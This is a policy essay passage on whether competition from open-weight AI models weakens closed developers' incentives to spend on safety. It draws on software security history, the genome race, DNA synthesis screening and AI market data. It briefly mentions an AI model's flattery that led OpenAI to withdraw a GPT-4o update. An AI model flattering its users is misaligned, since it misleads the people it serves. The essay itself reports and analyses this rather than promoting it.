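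In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. He was investigating why logging in took about half a second longer than usual. One volunteer had maintained the tool for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions and gaining his trust, then added the backdoor. Freund found it before it reached the main stable versions of Linux. A closed company paid his salary, but luck played a large part in his discovery.

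Lack of money only partly explains these failures. Microsoft had far more money than OpenSSL, yet it had to fix a critical flaw in its own encryption library in November 2014. Many skilled people also look at popular open-source code without noticing subtle mistakes. But the episodes do support the prediction that responsibility shifts. Companies relied on work they did not pay for, contributed after a public failure, and left similar weaknesses in place elsewhere. In the Linux Foundation's survey, contributors also showed little desire to spend more time on security.

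Companies that build products on an open-weight model could make the same mistake if each assumes that the original developer or another user has tested the model. A closed developer that trains its own models would avoid this problem, but it still relies on open-source software to train them and run its servers.

### Who suffers, and who can install a fix

In 2001 a company that ran IIS, Microsoft's web server, paid to clean up its own computers after an attack and could save money by switching to another server. But attacks on insecure servers also harmed other people. CERT/CC (2001), a US centre that coordinates responses to computer attacks, reported that scanning and emails from the Nimda worm had made some networks unusable, and Bugtraq, a security mailing list, had reports of trouble on Apache servers. *Modeling the Security Ecosystem* (2009) describes insecurity as an externality,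 a harm that falls on people outside the sale. Customers had little reason to press Microsoft about harm to others.

Suppose an insecure server causes $50,000 of damage a year, and its owner bears $20,000 of that. The owner will pay up to $20,000 a year extra for a server that prevents the damage. If an AI model helps a criminal do $50,000 of damage to a stranger, the customer may bear none of it. Sometimes the customer is the criminal, and sees a safeguard as a fault in the product. Honest customers may also dislike a safeguard if it often blocks harmless requests.

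The software cases are therefore most useful for thinking about harms that customers suffer and notice, such as false answers, leaked data and unreliable agents. An open rival might well push closed developers to reduce these. It is less likely to make them spend more on preventing misuse, and might encourage them to relax safeguards that lead customers to switch products.

Customers' reasons for leaving also matter. Companies that left IIS for Apache expected to be safer. Those that move to an open-weight model to keep their data private have a similar motive, and a closed developer could respond with stronger privacy protections. But customers who leave to escape safeguards against misuse give the developer a reason to weaken those safeguards.

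Closed AI developers can also fix their products faster than Microsoft could. *The Attack of the Clones* examined 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. When attackers began using a flaw, the median share of computers with the patch was at most 14%. When an AI company changes a model on its own servers, it immediately protects everyone who uses it there.

Fast repairs can encourage carelessness before release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) showed mathematically that cheap patches give a software company reason to launch sooner with more faults and fix them after it has more customers. A closed AI developer under pressure from a free model could do the same. Fixing faults after release works tolerably well when they show up in ordinary use, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, but not when a model helps someone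 do irreversible damage on its first day.

An open-weight developer cannot count on users to install later repairs. Most companies wanted the corrected versions of OpenSSL and Log4j because the flaws exposed their own computers. Even so, a US government review board warned in 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j might remain in use for a decade or longer. Someone who uses an open model for fraud has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses to help.

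## Biotechnology history: open data, races and shared screening

Open and closed organisations have also competed in biotechnology. In the late 1990s, a public project that published its data daily raced a company that sold its data, and drug companies funded freely available data to weaken their rivals' exclusive claims. The DNA synthesis industry offers a closer parallel to AI safety spending, because some companies pay to screen for dangerous orders while competitors can skip screening and charge less.

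### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. Governments and charities in several countries paid for it. David Haussler, who worked on the project, recalls in UCSC Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that successful biologists at the time usually kept their data to themselves for as long as they could. That habit would have ruined the project, because many laboratories had to fit their pieces of the sequence together.

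In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should put new sequences in the public domain within 24 hours, according to yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996) lists the American, British, German, Japanese and European funding bodies whose officials and scientists endorsed the rules. By early 1998 funders had made daily release formal policy, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). The idea came from worm biologists, who shared their data daily to check its quality and coordinate their work.

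In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera Genomics, to sequence the human genome by 2001. He planned to sell access to the results and seek full patents on a few hundred genes, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded much of the public sequencing project, promised more money for its sequencing centre near Cambridge. The public project then brought its deadlines forward twice.

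| Date of plan | Target for a rough draft | Target for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | none | 2005 |
| October 1998 | end of 2001 | end of 2003 |
| March 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 |

Celera and the public project announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public draft covered about 90% of the part of the genome that laboratories could then sequence. It had roughly 150,000 gaps, and nobody yet knew the order of many of the pieces. The project had put off most of the work of closing gaps and correcting errors, but it kept the staff and money to do it later, and finished in April 2003. The version it described in 2004 raised coverage to 99%, with 341 gaps and about one error per 100,000 letters.

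Openness alone probably did not cause the hurry. The project kept its 2005 target for more than two years after the Bermuda meeting and changed it only after Celera appeared. Its leaders feared that a company would finish first and charge for the results or patent them. If Celera had promised to publish its data every day, the leaders would have had much less reason to rush.

Factors other than Celera also helped speed up the public project. The Wellcome Trust was already considering a request to accelerate the work when Celera launched. Two of the project's leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had been promoting a faster and rougher approach since the mid-1990s. Celera's parent company also sold the same new sequencing machines to both sides, which let both work faster.

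The free data made Celera's job easier. The company had planned to read each stretch of the genome about ten times, which helps to catch errors and join the pieces. Instead, it read each stretch about five times and added public data equivalent to roughly three more readings. The public project could not use Celera's data in the same way. Similarly, a closed AI developer can learn from an open rival that cannot learn from it in the same way.

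The genome race is good evidence that rivalry leads to haste, but it was the open side that brought its dates forward. The race is therefore weaker evidence for the racing prediction, in which a closed developer hurries because an open rival has appeared. Celera, the closed developer, had an ambitious schedule from the start, and its managers may have intended to move that fast even without an open rival.

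Haste also had mild consequences. A researcher who relied on a faulty stretch of the draft might waste months, but the draft was unlikely to hurt anyone, and the project could publish a correction the next day. Leaving errors to fix later is much riskier for an AI model that could help someone do serious harm as soon as it comes out.

### What happened to the genes Celera held

While Celera controlled some of the data, researchers had to accept its terms to use them. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how this affected later research. Celera's control over the genes it had sequenced first lasted up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and put them in the public domain. Williams could compare these genes with genes that had always been public, and follow the same gene before and after its release.

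Celera's terms reduced later research and product development, such as papers and diagnostic tests, by about 20 to 30% compared with similar public genes. The gap did not close when Celera's genes became public, perhaps because researchers had already built up knowledge and tools for other genes.

A possible weakness is that Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with. Following the same genes over time reduces this problem but cannot remove it completely. Williams also took the date Celera sequenced each gene as given, so the study does not show whether research would have gone faster or slower if Celera had never entered the race. The public project might then have kept to its original timetable.

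In 2019, however, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had little effect on later research, on average. One difference is that a patent application publishes the sequence, while Celera's contracts restricted access to the data. Closed AI developers are more like Celera in this respect because they withhold their weights.

If the same pattern holds for AI, publishing weights will lead to more outside research than selling access would. Some of that work will make models safer, and closed developers can adopt it at little cost, but some will make the open model more capable and reduce the closed developer's lead. Williams's estimate combines all kinds of follow-on work, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

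### Paying for free data to weaken a rival

Drug companies had begun to worry about exclusive gene data several years before Celera existed. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham bought privileged access to Human Genome Sciences' gene database. Its competitor Merck responded in 1994 by paying Washington University in St. Louis to identify fragments of human genes and publish them. The project was called the Merck Gene Index, and Merck reserved no early access for itself.

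Merck could be this generous because it sold drugs rather than gene data. It needed gene data to make those drugs, so it gained if the data became cheap. NVIDIA has a similar reason for publishing AI models.

A company that had already applied for a patent on a sequence might still win rights over it after someone else had published it for free. The private databases were also larger at first and came with better software. The free data that Merck funded reduced what database companies could charge for basic data, but they could still sell a better product, as closed AI developers do when they compete with open models.

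In April 1999, ten competing drug companies joined the Wellcome Trust in the SNP Consortium. A SNP is a place where one letter of DNA commonly differs between people, and SNPs can help researchers find genes involved in disease. The main public database held about 4,000 SNPs at the time. The consortium planned to spend $45 million over two years finding 300,000 more, and to post them online every month (Bioprocess Online, 1999).

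The consortium also filed patent applications, mainly to establish when it had discovered each SNP so that nobody else could claim that SNP later. By 2001 the consortium and the public genome project had published a map of more than 1.4 million SNPs.

Russo wrote in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* that the agreement offered the companies little direct or immediate profit. The cost to each company was also low. Russo put the Wellcome Trust's share at $14 million, which leaves about $3.1 million per company, while California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME* says each company paid $2.5 million.

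The companies also hoped open data would help them get drugs approved. Some planned to use SNPs in tests that predict how a patient will respond to a drug. *Genomics in the public domain* explains that these companies expected regulators to trust the tests more if other scientists could examine and challenge the markers behind them. A company that sells AI to hospitals or banks might value an open model for a similar reason.

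Companies that buy access to AI could try the same strategy, but it would cost them far more. Ten customers splitting a $500 million training run would each pay $50 million. They would also soon have to pay again for a new model, whereas a SNP map stays useful for many years.

The sellers of gene data did eventually leave the business, as the relief prediction implies. Incyte, another large database company, left in 2004 to concentrate on drugs. Celera stopped selling its database in 2005 and gave the data to the public. But both companies also faced a collapse in biotechnology share prices after 2000, and the free data probably took years to drive them out. During those years, they kept sequencing and applying for patents. An AI company with plenty of investors' money could also keep racing long after open models had started to reduce its profits.

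### Why a patent commons attracted few contributors

Merck and the SNP Consortium put their data in the public domain, so anyone could use it without giving anything back. CAMBIA, a small Australian nonprofit, tried sharing with conditions. It had invented a way of adding genes to plants that avoided a heavily patented method, and in 2005 it began offering the invention under a licence called BiOS (Biological Open Source). Anyone could use the invention, but they had to make discoveries based on it available to others, according to India Environment Portal's *Biotech for all* (2005).

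In *Science as Social Enterprise*, CAMBIA's founder, Richard Jefferson, wrote that he hoped to make research tools cheap enough for small local companies to solve problems that were not profitable enough for large ones.

The companies with the most to contribute had the least incentive to accept a duty to share, because they could trade their many valuable patents for most of what they needed. Science|Business' *Out to break biotech's IP stranglehold* names the plant-science branch of the German company BASF among the first 50 licensees. Jefferson said BASF had entered plant biotechnology late and owned fewer technologies than its rivals, so it had less to offer when companies traded patent rights. The pattern is similar in AI, where developers with smaller leads are more likely to publish their models.

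Patents also make a poor basis for an open-source licence. A programmer gets copyright automatically and for free, which is enough to support a share-alike licence like Linux's. An inventor has to apply for a patent, pay fees in each country and wait, often for years. Contributors to *Biological Open Source*, a discussion on an Open Source Initiative mailing list, also asked whether requiring users to hand back improvements restricted them too much for BiOS to count as open source.

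Before it could sell a modified crop, a company that accepted the licence still needed many other patented tools and then had to pay for field trials and regulatory approval.

*Before Peer Production* (Grewal, 2017) uses the term "infrastructure gaps" for missing foundations that hold back this kind of cooperation in biology. Its main example is the BioBricks Foundation, a synthetic biology nonprofit that chose a public-domain strategy for its standard genetic parts.

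Open-weight AI has better infrastructure, because people can download, adapt and share a model in an afternoon. But CAMBIA's experience suggests that a licence requiring AI developers to share their improvements would mostly attract those that are behind.

### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

Many laboratories order DNA online by sending a sequence as text to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it. In 2002 scientists showed they could build a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Four years later a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a small piece of the smallpox virus's sequence for delivery to a house in London. The piece was harmless by itself, but the story embarrassed the industry.

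Some companies were already screening orders for synthetic DNA, though no law required it and it cost money. They checked who the customer was, compared each sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and had an expert review any match. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), companies formed a first consortium in 2006, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A group of German companies then began drafting a code of conduct that included expert review.

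In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper standard. Software would compare orders with a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences, and no expert would review the results. This would have been faster but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan by September.

In November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol included expert review after all. Members agreed to screen every sequence and customer, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and follow the relevant regulations. The five companies had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, by their own estimate in ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. (ATUM is the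 later name of DNA2.0.)

The dispute shows how competition can lower a safety standard and how companies can prevent that. A few large manufacturers could agree on a common rule, and their critics understood the subject well enough to notice a weaker rule. The US government was also preparing its own guidance, which it published in draft eight days after the consortium's launch.

### The cost of being careful

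A company outside the consortium can charge less because it does not pay for screening. It can also deliver faster and ask fewer questions. The price advantage has grown because DNA has become cheaper to make while the wages of the experts who screen orders have not fallen. If screening adds an average of $5 to the cost of an order, that is 1% of the price of a $500 order but 10% of the price of a $50 one. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that companies that screen are finding it harder to compete on cost with those that don't.

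Customers also cannot easily tell which providers screen properly. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that there was no agreed way to verify a company's claims, so a careless company could make the same claims as a careful one. AI developers have a similar problem when they try to persuade customers that one model was safety-tested more thoroughly than another.

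If a customer can get the same DNA elsewhere, a refusal prevents less harm. The prediction of shifted responsibility implies that companies would then spend less on screening orders. Instead, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) extended its screening protocol several times and published a third version in September 2024. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies widely followed the government's voluntary guidance. This is evidence against the strongest form of the prediction, because companies kept costly safeguards for years while cheaper competitors went without them.

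But the companies had selfish reasons to keep screening. Epstein and colleagues note that a supplier can be liable for sending legally controlled sequences to someone not authorized to have them, even though no law requires it to screen. An attack using a company's DNA would ruin its reputation and might damage the whole industry. The founders of the first consortium also wanted to influence regulation before a disaster led to badly designed laws. Closed AI developers share some of these reasons, but their legal liability for misuse is less settled.

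The voluntary system never covered every supplier. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones remained inconsistent. Someone with bad intentions needs only one supplier willing to fill the order, so those with inconsistent screening can matter more than their market share suggests.

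In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This is more demanding than covering 80% of capacity, since a few large companies can account for most of it. They also want policies to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Open-weight models leave no such uncertainty, because anyone can download several and test in private which ones will help.

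### From voluntary checks to federal rules

Companies that screened DNA orders wanted rules that would also bind their competitors. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. This gave suppliers a reason to screen without regulating them directly, because those that refused would lose federally funded customers.

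The framework had a weak start. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied, and the requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks.)

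Under the new policy, a supplier must send every order of at least 50 DNA letters through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who buy from a supplier that doesn't meet these requirements can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that government verification replaces the earlier reliance on suppliers' own declarations.

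The rules do not take full effect until October 2027. They also do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them still has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work also depends on money that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough funding for it.

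Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the private market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026, and a House bill followed in August. Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Major American manufacturers have endorsed screening legislation that would cover the whole market. They already pay for screening, so a law would raise their competitors' costs more than their own. This does not make the law a bad idea, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules can entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily. They think clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would help smaller suppliers. A closed AI developer that supports safety rules for everyone may also be motivated by both safety and competitive advantage.

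A national screening law could push some buyers towards cheaper foreign suppliers, but many foreign companies would probably comply to keep their American customers, who buy about 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Large Chinese manufacturers, including BGI, have already joined the IGSC even though China has no national screening policy. The European Union is considering a mandatory scheme, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue.

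### What a supplier can control

DNA suppliers keep control because they make a physical product for each order. A supplier that learns of a new danger can refuse the next order, much as a closed AI developer can change the model on its own servers. A developer that has published its weights cannot change the copies that others have already downloaded.

The nearest biological equivalent to a downloaded model is a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. But it applies only to newly sold machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

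Open weights are even harder to control than these older machines. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, and the developer cannot count the copies, whereas a synthesiser manufacturer can count the machines it has sold. Governments could place conditions on companies that host open models, as they now do on DNA suppliers, but those conditions would not apply to someone who runs a copy at home.

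Public funders could also make daily data release a condition of their grants to the genome project. Private investors pay for most frontier AI training, so a government that wanted all developers to publish their weights, or to test them in a particular way, would generally need to pass a law.

DNA screening can still reduce the harm from AI models, whether their weights are open or closed. A model might help someone design a dangerous sequence, but that person would usually need a supplier or a machine to make the DNA. If screening worked well, releasing an open model would add less risk, and so would a closed developer's decision to relax its safeguards. Either developer might then rely more on DNA suppliers to prevent misuse, though some suppliers still have no legal duty to screen. Gronvall points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch,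 so a developer that relied on screening alone would leave those routes unguarded.

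## Market data: capability gap, prices and profits

In software and biotechnology, an open rival mattered most when customers did not need the closed product. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months and cost much less, but closed developers' sales have kept growing.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a single scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November. But the gap shows no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026,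 was 175 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that open-weight models lagged behind frontier models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

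Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The estimate uses data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. When a closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open one can complete a task of about seven hours. Mozilla found that the length doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla's calculation is simplified and such trends often change.

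The estimates differ partly because researchers count from different days. Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 January, a better one replaces it on 1 March, and an open model matches the January model on 1 May. Raschka would count four months, starting when the January model came out. Epoch AI would count two, starting when the better closed model replaced it. Epoch AI also treats two models as level if the difference between their scores could easily be due to chance. If it required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag it reports would be six months instead of four.

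Raschka's main figures also measure the lag on the day an open model is released, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by one day each day until a better open model appears, and for K3.1 Pro it had reached 93 days by 3 December. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in its period.

The choice of test also matters. The table shows four results for one open model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Both hacking results come from AISI. The other two come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* and from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding, research and other work by AI agents.

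| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Work by AI agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

In one of the long attacks, a model had to complete 32 steps across a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer tests of this kind and considers them weaker evidence, but the results suggest that open models are further behind on tasks that require many steps in a row.

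Open models also lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may train their models harder for the public tests. A customer's own work is more like a private test, so the longer lag may better indicate how much business closed developers stand to lose.

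### What testing costs when rivals are close

All these estimates start from the day a closed developer releases a model, which may be long after it finishes training. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the launch of Claude Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. A closed developer that tests a model for longer before release therefore shortens its measured lead.

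Suppose a closed model earns an extra $100 million a month until an open model matches it, ten months after the closed developer finishes training. If the developer tests for three months before release, it has seven months left to earn $700 million. If the open model arrives after six months instead, the same testing leaves three months to earn $300 million.

A shorter lag leaves less money to pay for training, even though each month of testing costs $100 million in both cases. If training cost $400 million, the developer that expects a match after six months could test for at most two months without losing money on the model.

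The calculation changes if the open developer relies on distillation, because it cannot start copying until the closed model is released. Testing then delays both companies, so the closed developer earns its extra income later but keeps most of it.

### Prices and usage

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Open models cost about 87% to 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Many companies can host the same open model, and some models had more than 20 hosts, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of running the model.

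Nagle and Yue (2025) also used OpenRouter data in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Because that comparison does not adjust for capability, Nagle and Yue also looked for cases in which customers used a closed model even though a cheaper open one scored higher. Switching all of these customers to the open model would have cut average prices by about 70%.

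Most customers stayed with closed models, which accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue in Nagle and Yue's data. In Demirer and colleagues' figures, the share held by open models rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up cheap closed models from xAI.

Usage moved sharply towards open models in 2026. Mozilla counted eight open models among OpenRouter's ten most used in August, and Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put the open share of tokens at 69.1%. But closed developers would receive about 78% of spending if their tokens cost eight times as much as open ones on average, as they did in summer 2025. OpenRouter also handled only about 1% of the market in 2025, and its customers can switch models unusually easily.

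Closed developers rarely respond to competition by cutting the price of an existing model. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open ones. Closed developers more often offer a better model at a similar price. Anthropic, for example, charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This gives some support to the racing prediction, because a company that competes on capability needs to keep producing better models. But stable prices could also mean that open models put little pressure on closed developers.

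Demirer and colleagues found that new Sonnet models mostly took customers from older Sonnet models, an example of Arrow's replacement effect. Anthropic therefore seems to have had its own customers who did not compare every model on price, which supports the LessWrong model's assumption of separate niches.

### Why buyers still pay for closed models

One reason is that benchmarks miss things customers care about. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though K3 scored higher on their own tests. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

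Running an open model also takes effort. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But teams were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one, which Mozilla attributes more to a lack of good tools than to a lack of capability. Closed developers usually include certifications and privacy terms that a company would otherwise have to arrange itself.

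Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons, including the cost of rewriting software for a new model, loyalty to familiar brands, and distrust of Chinese models. Customers may also value a safer model, or a supplier they can take to court. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations, which have very different implications for safety. If customers pay extra because a closed model invents fewer facts or leaks less data, competition from open models gives the closed developer a good reason to protect that advantage. If they pay because switching is inconvenient, the developer can keep them without making its model any safer. In either case, the developer has little reason to prevent misuse that harms strangers, as the history of web servers suggested.

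Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1% to 3.5%, partly because closed developers sell cheap small models too. This calculation holds closed prices fixed, so it understates what open models save customers if they also keep closed developers from raising prices.

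### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. Three months earlier, the US government's AI testing centre had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the American frontier (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Independent testing by Artificial Analysis placed K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

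K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. This is a much smaller discount than Demirer and colleagues found for open models in general. In Mozilla's figures for 1 September, the best open model likewise cost 60% as much as the highest-scoring closed one, though only 30% as much as Fable 5. Strong open models may let closed developers charge more than the 2025 averages suggest. DeepSeek raised its prices that August, more than doubling what it charged for output.

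K3 also needs a lot of hardware. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Few customers own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends, so most have to rent the model from a host and give up some of the privacy and control that attract people to open models. Mozilla found that the best open model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one able to run on a single chip scored 23 below.

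Competition brought customers some benefits that summer. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that companies were handing out "usage resets", which restore a subscriber's allowance early and so work like a temporary price cut. They linked the resets to competition spreading beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not attribute them to K3 alone.

Launch dates are harder to interpret. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the period that began with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every 120 days in the previous period and every 213 days before that. The faster pace could equally come from the two companies racing each other as from a response to open releases. With launches this frequent, one will often follow a strong open release within weeks by coincidence. Altman's promise to bring releases forward after DeepSeek's R1 is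 better evidence of a response, because he announced the change himself.

K3 provoked a large political response, but it did not stop Anthropic from growing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reported that the company's revenue rose about 47% between the second and third quarters, the period in which K3 came out, after rising about 144% the quarter before. In dollars, these percentages imply an increase of roughly $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion. Open models may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may competition from OpenAI, and no company can more than double its sales every quarter indefinitely.

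### How bond markets reacted

Investors might reveal what they expect from open models before companies change their behaviour. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren examined interest rates on US government bonds around 47 model releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, long-term rates typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about the same amount for open ones.

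More detailed estimates, which adjusted for overlapping releases and the general trend, showed a fall of 13 to 18 basis points for 30-year bonds around closed releases and a rise of 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference between the two was fairly robust, but in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from chance. Neither the models' distance from the frontier nor the open models' country of origin explained the pattern.

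These movements reveal little about safety because very different beliefs can have the same effect on interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, so in theory either belief raises long-term rates. Open models might also raise them for an ordinary reason, such as more companies borrowing to build their own AI systems. The release dates might also have coincided with other economic news.

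Share prices would be a more direct guide to closed developers' expected profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in 2023 and 2024. Björkegren found some signs that large American technology companies' shares did worse around open releases than closed ones in those years, though the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. The company had lost much of its lead over open models on public benchmarks, but it could still charge several times their price for its best model. This suggests that it has kept its economic rent so far.

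Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, or $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would exceed that revenue, at $89.5 billion a year.

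Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, and a long pause that let open models catch up would be very expensive for it, as it would be for the indebted company in the earlier example. However, the commitments do not force Anthropic to spend less on safety. It could do testing and safety research with some of the computing power it has already promised to buy, although it would give up whatever it could have earned by using that capacity for customers.

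Rising spending on frontier training would be evidence against the relief prediction only if demand could not explain it. Demand could explain it, since Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. Investors could reasonably have expected strong open models and still expected enough customers to pay for a much larger company. The spending commitments also cover computers that serve customers, not just those that train new models.

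### How to measure the effect on safety

None of these data measure safety spending. A closed developer with high revenue might spend a lot or very little on safety, and one that cuts its prices might still test its models carefully.

A better study would collect confidential monthly records from several closed developers, covering the staff time and computing power they spent on safety, the days between the end of training and release, and any safeguards they added or relaxed. Researchers would then look at what changed after open releases that were stronger than forecasters had expected, since a developer that anticipated a strong release might have changed its plans months earlier.

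They would also need to separate the effect of open models from that of competition among closed developers. They could compare companies that earn different shares of their revenue from work an open model can do. Suppose company A earns 60% of its revenue from such work and company B earns 20%. After a strong open release, A cuts its testing time from 80 days to 60, and B from 80 to 72. If both companies' testing times would have changed by the same amount without the release, A's greater exposure to the open model accounts for 12 days of its 20-day cut.

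Shorter testing time alone would not show that a company had become less careful, since it could have automated its tests. Independent testers could spend a fixed number of hours trying to get around each new model's safeguards, and compare their success before and after the open release. To look for relief from racing, researchers would track the computing power set aside for the next training run. To look for shifted responsibility, they could check whether a developer relaxed safeguards only on tasks that an open model had just made widely available.

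Researchers would also have to report safety spending both in dollars and as a share of the total. If a company doubles its budget from $10 billion to $20 billion while safety's share falls from 5% to 4%, its safety spending rises from $500 million to $800 million. Whether that is enough depends on how much more dangerous its models have become.

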